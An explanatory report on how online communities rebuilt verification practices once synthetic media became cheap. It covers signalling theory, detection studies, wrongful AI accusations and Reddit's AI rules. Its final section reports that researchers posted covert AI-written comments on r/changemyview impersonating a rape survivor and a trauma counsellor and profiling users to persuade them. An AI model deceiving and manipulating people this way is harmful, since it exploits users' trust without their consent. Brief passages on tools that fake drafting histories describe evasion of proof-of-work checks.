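# How online communities rebuilt trust practices after synthetic media arrived

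## How strangers online decided what to believe, and what cheap fakes changed

Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered. Between 2022 and 2026 they became cheap to make and hard to distinguish from authentic media. This weakened the evidence that people who meet only online had long relied on, such as a photograph of the goods, a well-written message or a plausible profile. Communities that depended on this evidence responded by changing their verification norms, which are the shared expectations about what someone must check, and who must check it, before the group accepts a claim or an item.

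Four kinds of community felt the change early. Forums, such as Reddit's discussion groups and the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, depend on posts from people their readers will never meet. In online marketplaces, buyers pay for goods they have not handled. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) groups, of which Bellingcat is the best known, investigate wars and crimes using publicly available material such as posts, maps and satellite images. A newsroom publishes strangers' pictures and testimony under its own name. A forum reader who trusts the wrong person may follow bad advice, and a buyer may lose the price of a phone. An investigator or editor who makes the same mistake can put an event that never happened into the public record.

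### What people checked before 2022

All four relied on some mix of three checks. People inspected the item itself for flaws, such as a shadow that fell the wrong way or odd phrases in a letter. They looked at the past conduct of whoever supplied it, often through a reputation system, which uses ratings, account history and vouching by others to help people decide whom to trust. They also traced the item's provenance, meaning where it came from, who made it and what anyone had done to it since. A reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture on the web, could show in seconds that a "new" war photograph was five years old.

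Donath's *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community* gives the best early description of how forum readers decided what to believe. It studied Usenet in the 1990s, a worldwide system of discussion boards with no editors to vouch for posts. In one example from 1994, Owen Koslov answered a question about keeping brine shrimp alive with advice on water circulation, filtration and feed, and included a home and a work address. Readers could judge both the knowledge in the reply and the name attached to it. They also considered the domain in the writer's email address. A post on oceanography carried more authority if it came from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institute's domain. When somebody on a free community account in Cleveland promised a hacker "BIG $$$", another user pointed out that nobody with big money would be writing from there.

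Those cues were already becoming less reliable. As internet access spread within institutions, Donath observed, a message from Woods Hole might come from a prominent oceanographer or from a temporary receptionist. Deception was common too. Spammers switched names, men posed as women, and in one of Donath's examples a high school student claims expertise on viruses in front of patients desperate for a cure. Forged photographs are older still. In 1917 two cousins in Yorkshire photographed paper cut-outs of fairies, and they later convinced Arthur Conan Doyle that the pictures were genuine. Sock puppets (extra accounts that one person runs while posing as several) and paid fake reviews were familiar problems long before AI could generate them. Generative AI made fakes cheaper, let one person make more of them, and reduced the skill required.

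### Why the checks worked: costly signals

The old checks caught enough cheats to be useful because passing them was more trouble for a cheat than for an honest person. A costly signal is evidence of quality or honesty because unqualified or dishonest people find it harder to produce. Donath took a version of the idea from biology. A stag needs real strength to carry big horns, so the horns are reliable evidence of strength. Biologists call this an assessment signal. A T-shirt that reads "Gold's Gym Powerlifter" is a conventional signal, tied to strength only by custom. Anyone can put one on, and if enough weak people do, the shirt no longer indicates strength. People keep using conventional signals because they take little effort for both sides. An employer can read a résumé much faster than they can conduct a long interview, and the résumé may be enough where a bad hire would do little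 damage.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) had already shown that a signal separates able from less able applicants only if it costs the able less. In Spence's example, employers can't directly observe whether a worker is worth 1 or 2 to them. Education of level y costs the less productive worker y and the more productive worker y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches level y* and 1 to everybody else. The less productive worker forgoes that education if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive worker gets it if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold for any y* between 1 and 2, so a threshold in that range sorts the two groups perfectly.

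Suppose a machine lets the less productive worker obtain the same credential for y/2, as the more productive worker does. The employer would then have to set y* above 2 to keep the less productive worker out and below 2 to bring the more productive one in, so no requirement can separate them. A text or image generator does roughly the same to a check that depended on effort, which is why asking for a longer letter or a sharper photograph does not restore the check.

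A signal can also separate people when it costs everyone the same, provided the honest have more to gain. Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, gave the exact condition for a game in which one player decides whether to trust another. Write R for what an honest partner earns from each exchange, δ for the probability of another exchange afterwards, T for what a cheat takes by abusing trust once, and P for what either gets if no deal happens. A signal of cost c is worth sending for the partner who plans to stay, and not for the one who plans to cheat and leave, when

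R/(1 − δ) − P > c > T − P.

Suppose a seller earns 30 a sale and has a 90% chance of each next sale, for an expected total of 300, while a scammer can take 200 once. If P is zero, spending 250 is worthwhile for the seller but not for the scammer. An account with years of good ratings works in much the same way, because only someone who plans to keep trading recovers the investment.

Signals don't have to be wasteful to be reliable. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) proved this for the standard models, contrary to what biologists had long held. An honest signal can be stable even if sending it takes nothing from the sender or benefits them, because stability depends on the trade-off faced by anyone who exaggerates. Online checks fit this account well. The owner of a camera needs only a pen and a minute to photograph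 it beside a handwritten note with today's date. Before image generators, a scammer with no camera needed either a real one or some skill at photo editing.

Much online writing worked the same way, though few people thought of it as a test. Tailoring a job proposal took time, and Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that employers on the freelance site Freelancer.com paid extra for that tailoring before language models arrived but not after. Personal messages took emotional effort. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that readers judge a message less warm when a label tells them AI helped to write it. It argues that the effort of putting a feeling into words had shown that the feeling was real, and that without this effort a recipient cannot tell someone who feels an emotion from someone who merely knows that the occasion calls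 for one.

Software projects that accept code from volunteers have had the same problem. In a survey on AI-written contributions, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 64.9% of respondents named a vague or generic AI-written description as a reason to put off a review, making it the most common reason. Only 23.4% gave much weight to an active profile on GitHub, the site that hosts many such projects. Far more valued how the contributor behaved during the review, with 82.4% citing professional replies to first feedback and 81.2% citing evidence of testing. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* interprets this as a move away from signals that AI has made easy to produce, but it offers that interpretation after the fact and says experiments should test it.

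### How much one piece of evidence is worth

Signalling theory gives the reason why a check works. To say how well it works takes a rule of probability that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it.

The likelihood ratio is how much more often the evidence appears when a claim is true than when it is false. A ratio of 20 multiplies the odds by 20, while evidence with a ratio of 1 is uninformative because it leaves the odds unchanged. The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*, a chapter from a book on forensic science, points out that the rule removes subjectivity from updating the odds but not from the starting odds.

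Take the handwritten note as an example, with invented figures. Suppose that 5% of listings in a marketplace are scams, that 98% of honest sellers can supply a photograph with a note, and that everybody who can supply one does. The odds that a seller is honest start at 19 to 1. If only 5% of scammers can produce the photograph, the likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.05, or 19.6, and seeing the photograph raises the odds to about 372 to 1. If an image generator lets 80% of scammers produce it, the ratio is 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2, and the odds rise only to about 23 to 1.

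| Scammers who can supply the note | Likelihood ratio of a note | Listings with a note that are scams | Listings without a note that are scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.6 | 0.3% | 71% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 4% | 34% |

When a seller supplied a note, the buyer's risk used to be about a twentieth of the marketplace average. Now it is 4% against an average of 5%, so the note has lost nearly all its value. A missing note is also weaker evidence of a scam, as the last column shows. Most sellers who could not supply one used to be scammers. Now about two in three are honest, so a marketplace that still turns them all away is mostly punishing honest members.

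In the table, a listing with a note has a 4% chance of being a scam, even though 80% of scammers can supply a note, because honest sellers far outnumber scammers. The two figures are easy to confuse, and the University of Dundee chapter warns of the same mistake in court, where lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy.

The example also holds the share of scams fixed at 5%, but in a real marketplace that share could change. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models people who imitate a trusted group, where the amount of imitation and how closely targets check for it affect each other. In the model, moderately accurate detection can keep imitation rare even when the stakes are very high. If that carries over to marketplaces, a check that still catches many fakes does more good than the table shows, because it also discourages scammers from trying, and losing it would do more harm.

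A community of mostly honest people can lose by demanding proof from everyone, depending on how common cheats are and how much damage each one does. In Przepiorka and Diekmann's model, once the share of trustworthy partners passes a certain threshold, the group as a whole does better by trusting than by spending resources on signals. In their laboratory experiments in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland, giving players a chance to signal did not raise the overall level of trust, and under some conditions lowered it. They attribute this to the many players who behaved decently even though they had a selfish reason to cheat.

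### How fakes became cheap, 2022 to 2026

Text and still images came first. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which make pictures from written descriptions, opened to the public in the summer of 2022, and OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT that November. Almost immediately, people could produce fluent prose in seconds at virtually no cost. Galdin and Silbert record that by April 2023 Freelancer.com had added a tool to its site that wrote workers' proposals for them. Pictures took longer to become convincing. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that American adults identify images from the early Midjourney models about 71% of the time.

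Voice cloning followed in early 2023, when the start-up ElevenLabs released a public tool that could copy a person's speech from a short recording. Generated video was still crude that spring, and a clip of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti spread online because it was so grotesque. OpenAI previewed its video generator Sora in February 2024. That summer, CBS News' *A new AI tool creates hyperrealistic photos. Can you tell the difference?* reported that image tools such as Flux were making it easier than ever to alter or fabricate a picture. Google's Veo 3 added matching sound and speech to generated video in May 2025.

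By then synthetic media were becoming both more convincing and more common. The number of deepfakes online (synthetic media that imitate real people or events) grew by roughly 900%, or tenfold, each year from 2023 to 2025, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*. For image models released since 2025, Das puts American adults' detection accuracy at 54%, close to chance. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?*, from about July 2026, said the distorted fingers and unnatural eyes people once looked for have largely disappeared.

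In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported that the company's image tools were producing more than 3 billion pictures a week. Eight weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) put the figure at 4 billion, with a low-quality image taking as little as six seconds to make. Most of these pictures presumably deceive nobody. But the September release was better at preserving the subject of a reference photo through several rounds of editing. This helps a shop that wants to show its product on a nicer table, and it is equally useful to a scammer who has copied a picture from somebody else's listing.

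In 2021, a scammer who wanted a photograph, a fluent message and a believable profile needed three separate skills, or the money to hire people who had them. By late 2026, one person could produce all three in an afternoon with general-purpose tools. That made it less safe to trust a stranger because several things about them fit together, a habit that used to protect people. Likelihood ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent, and a photograph, a message and a profile made with the same software are not. Genuine evidence also lost force, which helps anyone who wants to dismiss it as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

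### The responses communities chose

Some people responded to synthetic media by examining items more closely. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) describes r/RealOrAI, a Reddit group that formed to judge pictures, videos and recordings collectively. It requires anyone who calls an item AI-generated to explain why. This approach always risks false positives, in which somebody wrongly judges a genuine item or a human author to be AI-generated. In other communities, moderators banned synthetic media, required members to disclose it, or gave themselves the power to delete it quickly.

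Marketplaces and their users more often demanded proof. The stronger forms use challenge and response, in which the doubter chooses at the last moment what the other party must show, so nobody can prepare it in advance. This tries to make faking harder than being honest again, a difference that generators had removed. But testing a claim can be risky, as Donath noted in writing about Usenet. Starting a fight with someone in a powerlifter's T-shirt would expose a fraud, but it could get the tester hurt if the wearer really is a powerlifter. Where a single test was too weak or too rude, communities relied on records of conduct, because a long history of good behaviour still takes years to build.

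OSINT groups and newsrooms put more weight on corroboration, which means testing an item against independent evidence. For example, they can compare a convincing image of a street with satellite images of the real one, which a generator cannot alter. Camera makers, software companies and some publishers tried to establish authenticity earlier, by signing files when they were captured or edited. They mainly use Content Credentials, signed records of a file's origin and edits that are attached to the file under a technical standard named C2PA.

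## Spotting fakes by eye: what individuals and crowds get right and wrong

Looking for flaws in an item is free and needs nobody's cooperation, so most people try it first. Researchers usually measure how well it works by showing volunteers about equal numbers of genuine and AI-made items and asking which is which. Recent studies report accuracy from 50%, which is what guessing would score, to 85%, and much of the variation comes from which items the volunteers saw.

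### How well individuals do

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested 136 people without forensic training on the kind of photograph that turns up in consumer disputes, such as cracked screens, spoiled food and receipts. To make the fakes, they had a language model describe 200 real photographs and gave the descriptions to six image generators. The volunteers were right 64.8% of the time. They caught 93% of the fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus and 83% of those from Hunyuan-Image-3.0, but only 51% from Flux-2-Max and 49% from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The last two figures matter more than the average because a scammer can choose the generator.

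Portraits can be much easier. For *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) had 1,664 adults judge real faces alongside versions made by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 in July 2025, and they scored 85.2%. In an analysis of almost the same group, accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties. By contrast, for *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) chose 120 difficult pictures, with fakes from Midjourney, and 165 users averaged 54%.

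Faces from newer generators can be easier to spot as fake. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators. Shown one face at a time, people scored about 57% with StyleGAN2, which dates from 2020, but between 75% and 82% with GPT-5 and nearly 90% with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The two newer systems often gave faces an overly polished look that untrained people noticed, while StyleGAN2's mistakes were small and local. Across pictures in general, however, Das found that fakes have become harder to spot. None of these studies tested the image tools that OpenAI released in autumn 2026, so their scores probably overstate how well people can spot fakes today.

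Training helps people spot fake faces when it targets the generator that made them. In the same experiment, a video of one to three minutes and five practice questions about GPT-5's typical mistakes raised accuracy on its faces from 82% to 94%. Five months later, Guo and colleagues found no significant decline among the 342 people who came back. A longer general course did not improve accuracy on GPT-5 faces and lowered it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces from 88% to 81%. But someone looking at a stranger's profile picture rarely knows which generator might have made it.

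With video, people do only a little better than chance. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants identified 62.5% correctly. On average, they predicted their own scores almost exactly but ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high relative to others. Those who were too certain about individual clips were also more willing to share them. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that 87 viewers caught 79% of clips that animated a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 made from a written description.

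For audio, Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game. The fakes came from 138 speech systems, and players learned the right answer after each clip. They were right 68.7% of the time overall, and caught 61.3% of fakes from commercial services. People do worse when they have to recognise a particular person's voice. In an experiment described in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. That figure is more relevant when a caller who sounds like someone's daughter asks them for money.

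People differ more in how well they spot AI-generated text than in how well they spot other synthetic media. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants scored 50–52% on AI-written profile self-descriptions. Teaching experience may help a little. In a test listed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. People who use language models for writing every day do much better. According to *Beyond Detection* (2026), they notice stock vocabulary like that on Wikipedia's list of signs of AI writing, but they also judge clarity, originality and formality, and they could still recognise AI text after it had been paraphrased.

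*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) deserves less weight, though its conclusion that readers cannot distinguish AI-written news from human writing at all is easy to quote. About 98% of its items were machine-written, which leaves very few human texts for comparison. The counts also don't match, since 1,054 people judging at least five items each would have produced more than 5,000 judgments, and the paper reports 2,318.

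### Which way people err

People can err by believing a fake or by rejecting something genuine, and an accuracy score doesn't separate the two errors. In the experiment on dispute photographs, Tan and colleagues found both about equally common, with volunteers missing 34.6% of fakes and rejecting 35.8% of real photographs. Volunteers rejected real receipts most often, at 51%.

There is some evidence that people are becoming more suspicious. Müller and Choong compared their results with those from a 2021 version of the same game. Accuracy on fakes had barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech had dropped from 72.7% to 64.1%. They attribute this drop to growing distrust of recordings. However, the real clips came from different collections in the two years, which may explain some of the drop.

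Other studies show no such lean. The viewers in Xue and colleagues' experiment favoured neither answer. Sarfraz and colleagues write that their viewers tended to assume videos were synthetic, but those viewers recognised 64% of real clips and about 57% of AI ones, which suggests a slight lean towards "real". People can also misjudge their own lean. When *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) asked two groups what they choose when they can't decide about an image, 70% of one and 89% of the other answered "AI". Yet both groups had recognised about 80% of the real images and far fewer of the fakes, so in practice they had mostly erred towards "real".

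### A crowd that checks its answers: r/RealOrAI

Laboratory volunteers work without searching the web or hearing what anyone else thinks. The Reddit group r/RealOrAI lets people do both, and its rules happen to produce an answer key. Members must mark each post as a request for help or as a challenge to which they already know the answer. On a challenge, nobody may reveal the answer in the comments, and a bot asks the poster for it privately. Twelve hours after the post goes up, the bot publishes the answer, if it has one, and a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the comments lean towards "AI", so earlier commenters judge without seeing either.

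Elmas collected the group's posts up to April 2026 and analysed those made after the bot arrived in May 2025. Of 898 challenges, 285 had both an answer and a crowd score. If a score above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "AI", the crowd was right on 72.3% of these. Calling everything real would have been right on 58%, because 166 were real and 119 were AI-made. The crowd mistook 55 real items for AI and missed 24 AI items.

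Over the year, the odds that the crowd would call a real item AI rose by about 16% a month (p = 0.007, meaning a trend this strong would rarely appear by chance). The crowd also seemed to get better at catching AI items, though that trend was less certain (p = 0.056). The two trends roughly cancelled out. Elmas writes in the paper's introduction that accuracy declined, but the paper's own test showed no significant fall (p = 0.22). A crowd growing more suspicious of everything would produce this pattern, but better generators or a change in what members chose to post might too. Elmas notes that the data cannot separate these explanations.

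Only 37% of posters told the bot the answer, which could bias the crowd's measured accuracy if posters who fooled the crowd were more or less likely to reply than those who didn't. For posts that received a crowd score, the possible effect is small, because only 24 of the 309 lacked an answer. The crowd's accuracy would be 67% if it was wrong on all 24 and 74% if it was right on all of them. A further 545 challenges had neither an answer nor a score, mostly because too few people commented in time, so the 72.3% accuracy describes the busier posts. It also depends on posters telling the truth, since nobody checks their answers.

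Elmas used language models to sort 10,745 comments in which members gave a reason, and 70.5% pointed to something visible or audible, such as a warped hand or an odd shadow. Only 3.9% traced the source, for example by finding an earlier copy of the picture. Members who did this concluded "AI" 32% of the time, compared with 53% for all comments. Tracing a source mostly helps confirm that genuine pictures are real, which is the judgement this crowd most needs help with. People who claimed first-hand knowledge of the subject, such as a horse owner judging how a horse moves, also leaned towards "real".

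From February 2026 the bot added a short summary of the arguments in each thread, and 20.6% of these summaries mentioned source-tracing. Elmas takes this as a sign that group discussion filters out weak evidence. Part of the rise over individual comments is arithmetic, since a thread with six such comments has about a 21% chance of at least one tracing the source. But by the same arithmetic nearly every summary should have mentioned a visual cue, and only 69% did, so the summaries do seem to favour stronger evidence. The comparison is also uneven because nearly all the summaries came from requests for help, where members may post a link that settles the matter, while the rules forbid this on challenges.

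Verdicts may improve as more members give reasons. On the 27 posts with at least four reasoned comments, a majority vote of those comments was right 85% of the time, though with so few posts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 94%. On the 20 posts with exactly three, the majority was right 45% of the time, because two suspicious members were enough to outvote the third.

### What an "AI" verdict is worth

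Challenges on r/RealOrAI were 42% AI-made, and when the crowd said "AI" it was right 63% of the time. The same crowd would do much worse where fakes are rarer. It caught 79.8% of AI items and wrongly flagged 33.1% of real ones. Suppose that it judged 1,000 pictures from a forum where 10% are AI-made:

- Of the 100 AI pictures, it would flag about 80.
- Of the 900 real pictures, it would flag about 298.

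If one picture in ten is fake, only 80 of the crowd's 378 "AI" verdicts, or 21%, would be right. The crowd is 2.4 times as likely to call a fake picture "AI" as a real one (79.8% versus 33.1%), so an "AI" verdict is more likely right than wrong only if more than about 29% of the pictures are fake. Its "real" verdicts would be right 97% of the time, but calling every picture real would be right 90% of the time.

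The example is somewhat harsh, because members choose difficult challenges and an ordinary holiday photograph should arouse less suspicion. But even if the crowd wrongly flagged only 10% of real pictures, fewer than half of its "AI" verdicts would be right. Unless fakes are common, a group that bans people on this evidence will mostly ban innocent people.

### What automated detectors add

Software has become far better than most readers at recognising AI text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents, including essays, news, fiction and reviews. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given only a simple instruction, each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Among 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.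 One of the paper's authors works for Pangram, although its main finding, that general models now match the specialist product at a lower price, does little to help the company.

The results for images are much less settled. In Tan and colleagues' test, four general-purpose models from late 2025 never classified a real photograph as fake, but they detected on average only 5.9% of the pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in June and July 2026 on the portraits that people had judged with 85% accuracy. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.8%. Claude Fable 5 detected all 132 AI portraits but also misclassified 15 of the 66 real ones as AI.

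The table applies the 10% example to these results. The materials differ, so it does not rank the judges on a common task.

| Judge and material | AI items caught | Genuine items flagged | "AI" verdicts that would be right if 10% of items were AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, dispute photographs | 65% | 36% | 17% |
| r/RealOrAI crowd, mixed media | 80% | 33% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5, portraits | 100% | 23% | 33% |
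| GPT-5.6 Sol, portraits | 87% | 1.5% (1 of 66) | 86% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, English text | 97% | 0.01% | 99.9% |

The false positive rate matters most here. Claude Fable 5 missed no fakes, but two out of three of its flags would be wrong. The rate also varies widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 68% of the real portraits as AI, while Llama 4 Maverick labelled fewer than 2% of them as AI but missed most of the fakes. A moderator who switches models could multiply the number of members facing an accusation without changing any rule. A single model can also be inconsistent. When Kim and colleagues varied the four labelled example pictures they gave each model before the test, about a quarter of the verdicts changed at least once over several runs.

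Detectors trained specifically for images or sound often do well on generators like those in their training data but worse on new ones. The compression and resizing that happen when people share a picture reduce their accuracy further. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside the listening game was right 94.5% of the time overall, but only about 84% of the time on fakes from systems that build speech with a language model, as many recent voice generators do.

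Text detectors struggle most with mixed authorship. When a model had rewritten or polished a person's text, the leading general models recognised the AI's part in roughly 80% of cases, in a sample of 860 documents. In the lightest version of one test set, AI had changed only about 2% of the words, and it is debatable whether a community should call that AI writing. The very low error rate also has limits. Desai and colleagues excluded non-English texts from it, and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of a set of recent news articles that Pangram considered human. Some of those articles may have been AI-written, but if they were not, the higher error rate is a serious problem for anyone screening in bulk. In a contest with 5,000 entries, all by people, an error rate of 0.01% would probably produce one false accusation or none, while 0.5% would produce about 25.

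A model is most useful as a check on a person's own judgment. Tan and colleagues found that people and models mostly made different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. The four models' mistakes were strongly correlated, so agreement among three chatbots about a picture is much weaker evidence than it seems.

### Wrongful accusations and proof of work

Artists and writers whose work is mistaken for AI can be banned, lose commissions or have their reputations damaged. Elmas's figures imply that the crowd in r/RealOrAI's digital art challenges labeled 5 of 23 human-made works as AI. The sample is small, but at that rate an artist who posted ten pieces could expect about two to be misjudged.

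In an early case from December 2022, moderators of r/Art, one of Reddit's largest art groups, removed a fantasy painting by the illustrator Ben Moran and banned the artist under a rule against AI art. Moran offered to show the working files, but a moderator replied that the style looked so much like AI that it would not matter if Moran had painted it by hand, and advised finding a different style. By then the group was judging whether the work resembled AI art, so evidence of how Moran made it could not have changed the decision.

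Writers face the same problem. In May 2026 people accused the author of a story entered for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of having used AI. The literary magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and was widely mocked for asking. The accusation failed, and the story won the overall prize. Desai and colleagues defend *Granta* as only a few months early, given how well models now perform. But a single result means little unless someone knows how often that model, given the same prompt, wrongly labels human writing as AI.

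People accused of faking their work usually try to clear themselves with records of how they made it. A writer can show dated drafts or a document's version history, which shows passages being added, moved and deleted. A digital painter can open the layered file, which keeps the sketch, colours and shading on separate layers that can't be told apart in the finished picture. Some drawing programs also record every stroke and play the session back as a speeded-up video. Someone who works by hand produces these records with almost no extra effort, while someone who generated the result in a minute has to fabricate them.

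That difference in effort is shrinking. PaintsUndo, a free tool released in 2024, turns a finished picture into a video of it apparently being drawn. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Layered, from late 2025, splits a flat image into separate layers. Other software types a prepared text into a document at human speed, with pauses and corrections, leaving a plausible version history. An experienced artist or editor may be able to spot these imitations by looking closely, since a real working file tends to contain abandoned ideas and odd decisions that its maker can explain. Most forum moderators don't have the time or training to examine files that closely.

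A patient cheat can generate a picture, trace it by hand and end up with authentic layers and an authentic recording, all without special software. This takes hours and some skill, so it deters people who use AI to save time, but it would not stop someone competing for a large prize.

Records are stronger evidence if they predate the doubt and someone else holds them. A sketch posted publicly six months ago is hard to backdate, as are drafts emailed to an editor. A live challenge is stronger still. A doubter can ask an illustrator to draw a new pose on a call, or ask a writer to explain why a scene moved between drafts and then revise a paragraph on the spot. This takes time for both sides, is unpleasant for an honest person, and favours people who work well under observation. Someone who paints on a single layer or overwrites old drafts may have no records to show, so a community that treats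 missing records as a sign of guilt will punish people for untidy habits.

A writer's earlier work is another kind of evidence, though it mainly helps famous writers. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could identify the author of 92% of stories by writers it reported knowing well, from the text alone. It could not identify the author of any of the 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. An established novelist could cite such a match as a sign that the style is their own, but a newcomer accused over a first publication could not.

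Even a perfect recording proves only who typed or painted, and a person can write every sentence of a story whose plot came from a chatbot. The same study tested whether models could recognise stories that people had written in their own words from AI-supplied ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI's in 98% of these stories, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in 30%. Before asking for drafts, a community therefore has to decide whether its rule covers the words, the ideas or both.

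## Bans, disclosure rules and fast deletion on Reddit, Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

When communities began to ban AI-generated posts in late 2022, their moderators had no reliable way to tell who was breaking the rule. Detectors have since become good at recognising text written entirely by a model, but images and work made partly by a person remain difficult. A rule can still be useful when nobody can prove a breach. Well-meaning members learn what the group expects, and some will comply without being checked. Moderators can remove a post without first arguing about its merits. The rule can also put the burden on the poster to account for the text or vouch for its claims.

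### Rules that moderators could only partly enforce

Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 volunteer Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023 for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2025). Together they ran more than 100 subreddits (Reddit groups), the largest with over 32 million subscribers. All 15 came from communities that restricted AI content, so the interviews show how such restrictions worked but don't represent how Reddit users in general felt about AI.

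Seven of the moderators said that members posted less AI content once there was a rule against it. One from r/AskHistorians, where people answer history questions at length, thought members had learned that others didn't want it. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive was more sceptical, because bots post regardless of the rules. These are impressions, and some of the fall could be because the novelty of ChatGPT was wearing off at the same time.

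Disclosure worked badly in at least one group. In late 2022, r/CryptoCurrency allowed posts partly written with AI if the poster said so. Many posters didn't, the quality of posts fell, and the members decided on a ban. Readers tend to think less of messages labelled as AI-assisted, which gives members a reason not to disclose.

To enforce their rules, twelve of the moderators looked for telltale phrases or forms. Six checked the poster's history, for example for a sudden change in style, and four relied on their knowledge of the subject. In r/museum, for instance, a 16th-century French academic painter whom nobody has heard of arouses suspicion. Six had pasted posts into detection software, which worked poorly in 2023. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts recalled that one tool flagged every poem as AI.

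All this took far longer than generating the text had. Most of the moderators knew how much a false accusation could hurt, so they often looked into a suspicion before acting on it. Moderators of r/changemyview tried to talk to the poster, and those of r/explainlikeimfive sometimes watched the account first. Lloyd and colleagues were concerned that most of the moderators trusted their own methods and seemed unaware that these might be biased, for instance against newcomers or people writing in a second language.

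A successful rule makes this problem worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 posts are AI-written, and that a moderator suspects 80% of those and 10% of the rest. That makes 160 correct suspicions and 80 wrong ones, so two in three are right. If a ban then persuades half of the people using AI to stop, correct suspicions fall to 80 while wrong ones stay at 80, so only half are right. Moderators therefore need stronger evidence after a ban than before it.

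### What Reddit's rules cover

Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, collected the published rules of public English-language subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. They used a language model to identify the rules about AI, after revising its instructions until its labels closely matched a human coder's. Among the 227,737 subreddits present both times, the number with an AI rule rose from 1,348 to 2,808, or from 0.6% to 1.2%. The share is small partly because most subreddits publish no rules. Of those with rules, about 4% had one about AI by November 2024. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, the share with an AI rule rose from 8.4% to 17.1%.

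The November 2024 data contained 4,458 rules about AI. About 55% were outright bans, 24% were bans with exceptions and 18% required disclosure, with some overlap between the categories. About 57% of the rules concerned images or art, and fewer than 7% mentioned text. Groups about art or celebrities made up roughly a third of the groups with AI rules, but 6% of the groups that published rules without mentioning AI.

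The rules' stated reasons were mostly about quality and effort. About 13% of rules mentioned low quality, 12% inauthenticity and 11% low effort, while fewer than 1% mentioned inaccuracy. At least two in five gave none of the eleven reasons the study coded. When a rule gives no reason, moderators have to work out whether someone who used AI to fix their grammar has broken it.

Social support groups were less likely than others to have an AI rule, which seems odd because their members want to hear from people who have been through the same thing. Lloyd, Gosciak and their colleagues suspect that communities tend to write rules after a dispute, so a group whose members already agree may never need one. If that is right, counts of AI rules are better evidence of where people have argued about AI than of where they object to it.

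A group about salsa allowed AI-written recipes if the poster made the salsa and supplied a real photo of it. The moderators didn't need to detect whether AI wrote a recipe because somebody had tested it. Image generators have since made the photo easier to fake.

### Deliberate deception on r/changemyview and r/Biohackers

On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and award a point, called a delta, to anyone who changes their mind. The group's rules forbade undisclosed AI text. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich nevertheless posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there to measure how persuasive a model could be. Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used a second model to guess the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location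 and politics from their posting history. They reported in a draft paper that the comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones, and that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI wrote them.

The moderators found out only because the researchers told them. In April 2025 the moderators informed the members, who were outraged. The moderators also complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university warned the lead researcher, and the team later decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. It said it had detected many of them, which suggests that checking how accounts behaved worked better than reading what they wrote.

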